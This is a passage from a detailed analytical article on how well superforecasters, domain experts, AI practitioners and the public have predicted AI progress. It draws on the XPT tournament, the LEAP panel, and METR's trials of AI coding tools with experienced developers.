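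Overall, he ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and then the Hypermind forecasters. A year earlier, he had expected researchers to do worse than Hypermind. He suggests that experts willing to register a forecast may forecast better than other experts. He also thinks effort matters, because his earlier impression of experts came from informal hallway conversations, whereas the XPT's experts gave precise forecasts and could win some money for being right.

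That explanation is plausible, and it is a good reason to be wary of machine-learning engineers' casual predictions. But nobody scored researchers' informal forecasts, so researchers may never have been as bad as Steinhardt thought, and there may have been no reversal to explain. He also notes that his own good result comes from only two questions.

Metaculus users had been accurate on the same two questions, which was partly why he trusted their forecasts for 2024. Their longer record on AI is less impressive. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that users had expected too much progress. Another analysis, from March 2023, found that their Brier score on some AI questions was worse than their average across all subjects.

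Inside information can also distort a ranking like this. One person who entered both the Hypermind contest and the XPT learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before it was public, and skipped the question for that reason. Anyone who answered with the same knowledge would have appeared to be an exceptionally good forecaster.

The original forecasts from August 2021 look even less accurate for the contest's later years. The Hypermind crowd expected AI to score 21% on MATH in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The 2023 result was 69.6%, and by 2025 an AI system had scored over 97% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems taken from the benchmark. But forecasters could revise their answers each year, so these figures don't measure their accuracy in the 2024 and 2025 rounds.

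### How the XPT worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives those two figures the other way round, but it also lists 88 superforecasters as having answered the questions about AI risk. The institute's breakdown of its experts by field adds up to 80.

Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, while 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. The institute recruited them by writing to companies, university departments and research organisations, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. It chose from hundreds of applicants based on their publications and work history. The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students.

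The experts were not a typical sample of people in their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were probably more interested in forecasting than most experts, and perhaps better at it.

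Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online teams, and later merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. At each stage, participants could discuss the questions and revise their answers. They also had to write down their reasons, and the institute offered prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

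For questions about 2024 and 2030, the institute promised prizes for accuracy once the results were known. That would not work for questions about 2050 or 2100, so it used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. The idea is that someone who carefully predicts what other well-informed people will conclude should also think carefully about the question itself.

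The superforecasters did better under reciprocal scoring, but only because they predicted one another better. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have had an advantage because they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. A high reciprocal score is therefore much weaker evidence of accuracy than a good score on resolved questions.

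The organisers hoped that people with opposing views would persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. Some participants blamed fatigue. Superforecasters and experts had been working on the questions for months before they met, and posting in the forum was optional by then. Another participant felt that written comments were a poor way to discuss complicated subjects and would have preferred calls.

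### Accuracy on the 38 resolved questions

The 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is about the gap between someone in the middle of a ranking of 100 people and someone seven places higher. The difference was not statistically significant.

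Members of a public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the sample as educated, so poor education is unlikely to explain the gap.

The institute doesn't explain in its summaries how it recruited these people or how long they spent on the questions. The XPT's participants had months to think, teammates to correct them and prizes to win. If the public answered the questions once, alone and quickly, much of the gap could come from effort rather than ability. ForecastBench has the same problem. AI engineers who take surveys usually answer once and alone, like the public in these comparisons.

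Individual participants did not beat either of two simple baselines, a forecast of "no change" and an extension of the current trend. Taking the median made the forecasts much more accurate, but the institute found only weak evidence that the combined forecasts were better than "no change" and no evidence that they were better than extending the trend.

Climate technology helps to explain how the two groups could be equally accurate overall when the experts did better on AI. Everyone expected too much progress on two climate questions, but the experts' errors were larger:

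| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

### The AI questions alone

Four of the resolved AI questions give the clearest comparison. Three concerned scores on benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests how well AI systems understand long passages of text. The other asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group put on what happened:

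| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

For the benchmarks, the institute's figures seem to be the probability forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A perfect median forecast would then get 50%, not 100%, so the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY means the result was only a little higher than they expected. A well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. Both groups were well below that, so both expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were much further off.

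On the same reading, the superforecasters did less badly than Steinhardt's early ranking suggested. Metaculus users had given an even chance that the MMLU score would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile. The superforecasters had given a 7.2% chance to a score as high as the actual one, so it fell just short of their 95th percentile, as did the MATH score. But Steinhardt ranked the two groups correctly, since the experts were closer on both benchmarks.

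### Scoring the Olympiad forecasts

Of the four forecasts, only the Olympiad one is naturally a yes/no question. Turning a benchmark forecast into one would mean picking a threshold score after seeing the result, and whoever had expected the most progress would always win. For the Olympiad, the outcome is 1, so the experts' Brier penalty is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 and the superforecasters' is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955. Their logarithmic penalties are −ln(0.086) = 2.45 and −ln(0.023) = 3.77.

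| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| Always answering 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |

The experts did better, but how much better depends on the scoring rule. The two groups' Brier scores were similarly poor, because both were confident that there would be no gold so soon. Their logarithmic scores differed more, because the experts thought the event 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. A person with no knowledge of the subject who answered 50% would have scored much better than either group.

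Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If the organisers had set two problems as hard as the sixth, AI would probably not have won gold that year. The experts' Brier penalty for 2025 would then have been 0.007 and the superforecasters' 0.0005, putting the superforecasters slightly ahead.

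Metaculus users also expected the gold too late. One reader of Steinhardt's first review noted that, after the Minerva result, they had moved their forecast from about ten years away to about seven, or around 2029.

### Why four outcomes are weak evidence

All four results came from language models becoming much better at reasoning between 2022 and 2025. Anyone who expected this would have done well on every question. The experts gave each outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is consistent with the groups differing mainly in how fast they expected language models to improve.

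To estimate how much this matters, we can calculate how often a well-calibrated forecaster would do as badly by chance. If the four outcomes were independent, such a forecaster would average 24.6% or less about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less about once in a thousand times. If the outcomes always moved together, the chances would be about 25% and 10%. The real chances are somewhere in between. The superforecasters probably did underestimate AI, but the results could easily make their error look more systematic than it was.

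The experts' advantage may also have come from optimism about technology in their own fields. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on the two climate questions. People may be more likely to enter a field if they believe in its prospects. If so, experts will tend to beat generalists when a technology advances quickly and lose to them when it stalls, without being any better at predicting which will happen. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, but it fits the results at least as well as the idea that AI experts have special foresight.

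Minerva's result came out close to the deadline for the first round of XPT forecasts, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they knew about it. He found that the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55% in that round, barely above Minerva's score, and suggests that they may have run out of time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament. One participant cited the failure of the Hypermind forecasts as a warning "to not underestimate future progress".

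Many AI practitioners also follow the field closely enough to hear about a result within days. This gives them an advantage only until everyone else learns of the result, and keeping up with the news is a different skill from judging where AI will be in three years.

The experts' figures may also depend on very few people. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, only five to seven AI experts answered some of the tournament's more technical AI questions. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, two or three people with different views could have changed the experts' median substantially.

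Other AI researchers might not have forecast as well as the XPT's experts. Those who answered ESPAI that same summer did badly, although on different questions. They were filling in a short survey, while the XPT's experts had volunteered for months of forecasting and could argue with colleagues. Steinhardt's distinction between hallway opinions and careful forecasts could explain why the XPT's experts did better.

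The next large batch of XPT questions will resolve in 2030, and some cover more than benchmarks. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Others ask about the share of people in developed countries who are working or looking for work, spending on computer research in the United States, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. These outcomes depend on employers, investors and governments as well as on how good the models are, so a group that was right about language models in 2022 could still get them wrong. The institute will also be able to check whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight. So far, participants' accuracy has not been clearly connected with how dangerous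 they think AI will be by 2100.

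## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and its public sample

LEAP has a separate group of people who build AI for a living, which Steinhardt's contest and the XPT did not. This group answers the same questions as other experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel about once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. Few outcomes are known yet, so the surveys show how the groups' forecasts differ but provide very little evidence about which group is right.

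*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, or *waves*:

| Expert group | People | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, mostly at top-20 institutions |
| Industry staff | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Most work for research institutes such as Brookings, RAND and Epoch AI |

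The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the second survey had responses from 277 experts (57 of them industry staff), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

Industry staff are the panel's closest match to AI practitioners, but they are far more eminent than the typical engineer. The institute looked for people who had contributed to leading AI models or who worked for heavily funded AI companies. Among the 59% of them for whom it has citation counts, the median is 9,100, compared with 7,100 for the panel's computer scientists. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the people the institute invited but only 8% of those who answered. The institute gives their answers extra weight to compensate, which works only if those who answered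 think like their colleagues who didn't.

The public sample is also unusual, because most of its members had already worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks. They have more practice with forecasting questions than most of the public, so they may also forecast better. The institute then added more people over 50 who identify as Republicans and more people who had not gone beyond high school, and weighted the answers to match the US population.

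Each wave has five or six questions, with background information, recent figures and rules for deciding the outcome. For most quantities, panellists give a median and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the result. They also explain their reasoning, and the institute offers prizes for accuracy. Experts get about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median member of the public 29. Superforecasters spend 90 minutes. If they turn out to be more accurate, the extra time may be part of the reason.

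### Do industry staff forecast differently from other experts?

LEAP gives little support to the common assumption that AI company employees expect faster progress than economists do. The institute took 68 forecasts from 14 questions on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, and compared every pair of expert groups on each forecast. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

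The institute considers this close to what chance would produce. At its 5% threshold, we would expect about 20 significant results even if all four groups held identical views, so 32 is somewhat high. But the comparisons overlap heavily, because the same people answered all the questions and each question produced several forecasts, so one or two questions could easily account for the extra 12.

The groups are also small. When two groups have about 60 members each, a difference is usually statistically significant only if a random member of one group has a higher forecast than a random member of the other at least 60% of the time. The average figure for experts and the public is about 58%, and the institute could detect that difference only because the public sample is so large. A single comparison between industry staff and economists could therefore miss an equally large difference.

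A rough calculation suggests that if industry staff had differed by that much from all three other groups on every forecast, more than 70 of the 408 comparisons would still have been significant. So the panel's industry staff probably don't hold very different views from the other experts, although they may expect slightly more or less progress.

The panel's experts don't seem to share the expectations of the best-known company leaders. In August 2025, Elon Musk agreed with a social media user who wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median expert on the panel expected white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A well-known executive's prediction is therefore poor evidence of what people who work in AI expect.

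### Where the groups differ

The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the same 68 forecasts and more on 21%. Superforecasters were much closer to experts. The two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable on 69%, while superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%.

Two later waves asked about software, companies and data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave, from late 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth, from April and May 2026. These are some of the median forecasts from the various waves:

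| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Capacity of the world's very large data centres, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year when AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
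| Year by which three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

The most cautious group varied by question. Superforecasters expected the fewest trips in self-driving cars but the most sales of AI-discovered drugs. The public expected tiny companies to become hugely valuable slightly sooner than the other groups. It expected more sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2027 than experts did, but fewer in 2040.

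Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why the public usually expects less progress. The institute compared members who had forecast accurately in its other studies with those who had forecast poorly, and neither group consistently expected more progress.

LEAP can also track how the same people change their minds, which ESPAI can't do because most of its respondents are new each time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

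The gap between superforecasters and experts halved in nine months, mostly because superforecasters moved towards the experts. They may have responded better to new evidence, or they may have started too low and had further to move. We can't confirm either explanation until we know how important AI is in 2040.

The same goes for all the differences in the table. If self-driving cars provide 18% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, the experts will have been much closer than the superforecasters, but if they provide 9%, the reverse will be true. We can't assume that experts will be right because they know more, or superforecasters because they have better records elsewhere. In the XPT, the experts' greater optimism about technology made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

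### A hint about overconfidence

Disagreement among the panel's forecasters offers some evidence about their calibration before the outcomes are known. For each numerical question, the institute divided the total variation in a group's forecasts into the uncertainty that individual forecasters express through their ranges and the disagreement between their central estimates. Among experts, uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%. Among the public, the shares are 37% and 63%.

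In a well-calibrated group, disagreement shouldn't exceed uncertainty. A calibrated forecaster's stated variance should equal, on average, the squared distance between their central estimate and the result. Disagreement is the members' average squared distance from their own mean, and their average squared distance from any result is always at least as large. So if disagreement exceeds uncertainty, the members must be further from the truth, on average, than their ranges imply, whatever the result. Carlini's readers revealed their overconfidence in a similar way.

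For the public, disagreement is about 1.7 times uncertainty. Because variance grows with the square of the width, the public's ranges would need to be at least 1.3 times as wide as they are now. The experts are at the borderline, so their ranges are wide enough only if the group's average forecast turns out to be almost exactly right every time. They are probably overconfident too, though perhaps only slightly.

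This is a rough estimate because the institute had to fit a curve to each person's three percentiles, and the variance depends heavily on the ends of the curve, which the panellists didn't specify. The percentages also combine many questions, and some people may be very overconfident while others are not.

### The outcomes so far

Two published forecasts for 2026 can already be partly checked. The first is for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of very difficult programming problems. In the fourth wave, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the level forecast for 2030 about five years early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this score guarantees a result of at least 33% for 2026.

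A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one, or about 7%. With so few problems, luck can change the score a lot. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more of 15 about 5% of the time.

The experts still expected too little progress. They were forecasting the best score any model would achieve, which often includes some luck when many models take a short test, but they could have allowed for that. Their forecast of 14% was at least closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been.

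The second early result concerns METR's *80% time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon that METR's staff forecast, because the system has to succeed more often. When the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

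On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median forecast was already too low, and the other two medians will be too if the horizon grows by another 25 minutes before the year ends. At METR's older, slower trend of doubling every seven months, the horizon would pass six hours by then.

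METR may not be able to measure that growth, because the same model's 50% horizon has already reached the 16-hour limit of METR's current tasks. A later model with a longer 80% horizon will probably exceed that limit, so the final figure could depend as much on how METR updates its tasks as on how AI improves.

On this question, the three groups' medians were within half an hour of one another, so the result barely helps us rank them. All three probably underestimated progress. The two questions also overlap, since both concern programming ability.

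### What the end of 2026 will settle

Both of these questions resolve at the end of the year, as do three from the fourth wave that concern companies rather than benchmarks. The first is about the share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies who will have a year's experience or less. The median expert expects it to stay near its current 7%. The second is about the value per employee of leading AI companies, which was $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be $13 million or less in 2026 and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. The third is about the capacity of very large data centres, which was 36 gigawatts in 2024.

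These questions will help test whether people forecast AI systems better than they forecast the wider world, as AI Digest's respondents seemed to. LEAP's early results don't fit that pattern, because experts have already missed badly on one benchmark. Five questions are far too few to rank the groups, and several may depend on the same boom in AI investment.

Two questions from the first three waves had a deadline at the end of 2025. One was about the best score on FrontierMath, which AI Digest's respondents also forecast. Scoring LEAP's answers to it would give a rare comparison between practitioners, experts and superforecasters, though a somewhat unfair one, because LEAP's panellists answered about half a year later and knew about more recent models. The institute's posts on the fourth and eighth waves give no accuracy scores for any group.

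The other question asked what share of US working hours involve help from generative AI. The institute showed panellists a starting figure of 2%, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%, about twice as high. AI Digest had the same problem with its outdated revenue figure. If LEAP's panellists turn out to have underestimated AI use, some of the error may have come from the survey's low starting figure.

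Some questions will barely separate good forecasters from bad ones even after they resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. If none occurs, that forecast will get a Brier penalty of 0.000009, while a forecast of 3% will get 0.0009. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though the second forecast puts the risk ten times higher.

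### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

One LEAP result attracted particular attention because it seemed to show how likely experts consider dramatic progress. In the first wave, panellists read three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but rarely finds original solutions to hard problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer.

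The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But it had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, so the figures were expected shares of votes rather than probabilities of the scenarios.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out the argument in detail. A forecaster could be asked for the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that most panellists will choose "rapid", or the share of panellists who will choose it, and the correct answers to these questions can differ.

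In one of titotal's examples, someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They also think there is a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance that it will do so by mistake if progress is slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

LEAP's actual question makes it even harder to infer a panellist's beliefs from their answer. Suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and expects the whole panel to agree on which outcome occurred. Both should answer 23%, because the institute scores answers by squared error, and the best answer under that rule is the average share they expect.

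We also can't assume that the panellists answered the question as written. It took up three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and didn't repeat at the end what the respondent had to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took the survey, said he misread the question. As titotal points out, the institute's own staff confused the questions when they wrote the report, so other respondents probably did too.

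The institute had sensible reasons for asking how the panel will vote. It can score that forecast, but it can't objectively score a direct forecast of rapid progress, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the white paper's authors, also argued that the question separates a stubborn person's own view from what they expect their peers to say. But titotal replied that one answer can't reveal both, since someone who answers 50% may expect rapid progress or may expect the panel to vote at random.

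The institute corrected the white paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the mistake had no large effect on the paper's findings, and titotal accepted that it didn't invalidate the other results. The experts' views on self-driving cars and data centres, for example, don't depend on this question. But the 23% had been the closest figure in the first waves to an expert probability of dramatic progress by 2030, and it can no longer be used that way.

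Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, while Metaculus users don't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Panellists who expected AI to stall would still have had to choose "slow" as the best match, so we can't tell from the 28% how many held that view.

The public's answers to this question are especially hard to interpret, and they don't show that the public thinks rapid progress is more likely than experts do. On average, the public expected 26% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, while experts expected 23%, although the public expected less progress than experts on most other questions. They may have thought that experts would exaggerate progress. Some may also have been unsure and split their answer fairly evenly between the three scenarios, which would pull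 the average towards 33%.

If a superforecaster can misread a question like this, untrained respondents will probably do so more often. A survey of AI engineers should ask for the probability of one clearly described event, and separate this from any question about what other people will say. titotal recommends asking both, because the direct question shows what people believe and the question about the panel can be scored. Readers of such a survey should check the original wording before treating a percentage as a probability.

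The institute later asked a clearer question about AGI. In the eighth wave, it had experts estimate the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. That answer is a probability, but it is still a forecast of what the panel will say.

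## Predictions of experimental results by developers and specialists

Most of LEAP's questions will take years to resolve, but researchers who are about to finish an experiment can ask people to predict the result and score the predictions within months. An experiment can also measure something people usually only guess at, such as whether a tool saves its users time. But even a large experiment often gives only one or two numbers to forecast.

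### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR ran the best-known study of this kind, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had over a million lines of code.

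Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, so that developers couldn't save AI for the tasks that suited it best. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and the average task took two hours.

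Becker and colleagues also collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of whom worked for leading AI companies. They all read a detailed description of the trial, including the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools. About a third could earn up to $100 for an accurate forecast, and the rest could earn up to $50.

On average, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Every group had expected AI to save time:

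| Forecast | Expected change in time | Distance from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 43 points |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less | 39 points |
| Economists | 39% less | 58 points |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 57 points |
| Simple baseline of no effect | No change | 19 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The true effect may therefore have been close to zero, but there was almost certainly no time saving as large as any group expected.

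The machine-learning experts were no more accurate than the economists, despite their knowledge of AI. The developers came closer than either group, perhaps because they knew their own projects, but a forecast of no effect would have been much more accurate. All three groups forecast a single number, so the trial can't establish that developers generally forecast better than experts. Becker and colleagues did not collect forecasts from superforecasters or the public.

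The developers were much better at comparing tasks. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to help most, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. They seem to have known roughly where AI would be most useful, even though they got its overall effect wrong. Similarly, most people could rank the treatments in DellaVigna and Pope's typing experiment, but non-experts misjudged how large the effects were.

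### Why using a tool every day may not teach people what it does

Before doing the work, the developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Becker and colleagues estimated that AI had slowed down three quarters of them.

One reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who finishes in 90 minutes has to guess how long it would otherwise have taken. Task times also vary so much that a 19% difference is easy to miss. The trial's confidence interval implies that about a third of tasks took more than 1.85 times or less than 0.54 times as long as predicted from their expected difficulty.

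The average developer completed about 15 tasks. If half of those allowed AI, and AI increased the time taken by 19%, it would still appear to have saved time for nearly three in ten such developers, even if they kept perfect logs and adjusted for difficulty. The effect would be even harder to see in ordinary work, where AI use isn't randomly assigned and people usually don't keep logs.

AI also changes how the work feels. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. People may reasonably prefer an easier task even if it takes 90 minutes instead of 75, but they can then wrongly believe that they finished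 it faster.

Some of AI's drawbacks affect people other than the developer using it. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a Harvard study in which Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that AI increased developers' code output by 30%, with no statistically significant increase in finished software. Reviewing a proposed change took 10.5 days on average, up from seven. Developers see the extra code immediately but may never connect the slower reviews with AI.

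These explanations are plausible but untested. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not fully explain why developers misjudged the effect.

METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers has similar problems. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to the three questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR designed two of those questions to get roughly the same answer, yet the answers differed. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

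The same respondents put AI's effect on the value of their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR would like to survey them again, but that would only test their forecasts against their own later estimates, not against AI's actual effect.

### Objections to the trial, and METR's follow-up

The trial's most obvious weakness is its sample. Its sixteen developers were experts working on code they knew intimately, not typical programmers, and Becker and colleagues say that AI may well speed up people who work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial is therefore not good evidence that AI slows down programmers in general. The sample is a much weaker excuse for the inaccurate forecasts, because the specialists knew the setting and the developers were predicting times for their own tasks.

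Inexperience with the tools doesn't clearly explain the slowdown. Although 93% of the developers had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. But AI slowed down those who had used Cursor about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Beyond 50 hours, AI seemed to save time, but that result came from one developer. After Becker and colleagues published, a second developer corrected an earlier answer and reported having used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including that developer's tasks reduces the estimated saving from about 25% to roughly zero.

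So the trial provides little evidence about people with long experience of AI coding tools. Some heavy users may also have refused to take part because they didn't want to give up AI on half of their tasks. These users could have been better at using AI, judging its effect, or both.

That problem grew much worse when METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original study, and reported two estimates:

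| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. More developers refused to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer did none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. If people withhold the tasks where AI would help most, the trial will tend to underestimate AI's benefit. METR thinks that developers probably benefited more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

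The follow-up doesn't change how accurate the original forecasts were, since they concerned particular tasks and the tools of early 2025. It does suggest that the developers may have been right about the direction of progress but early by a year or so. Their forecast of a 24% saving falls inside the follow-up's interval for returning developers, though outside the one for new recruits.

A blogger's reanalysis also suggests that developers could still tell which tasks suited AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI saved developers 6% of their time overall and 12% on tasks where they had forecast a large saving. But developers withheld some tasks from the experiment, which could distort both figures.

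### When would AI match virologists on a test?

Biology specialists underestimated AI when they forecast its score on a test, unlike the developers and experts in METR's trial, who expected too much from it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

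In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought AI would first match the best team after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched that team. Most forecasts were therefore more than five years too late. The institute thinks AI had probably reached another of the study's thresholds too.

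On the virology test, which is only one outcome, neither subject knowledge nor a strong forecasting record prevented this error. Of the experts, 78% held a doctorate, but someone can know how virologists solve problems without knowing how quickly language models are improving. Superforecasters had also expected too little progress on the XPT's benchmarks.

Epoch AI's article on the AI Digest survey seems to read too much into the result. It says that a 2025 study, apparently this one, found that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI helps people. A high test score shows that an AI system can answer questions, but it does not show whether the system helps a person do the work. A later experiment measured that directly.

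### How much would AI help novices?

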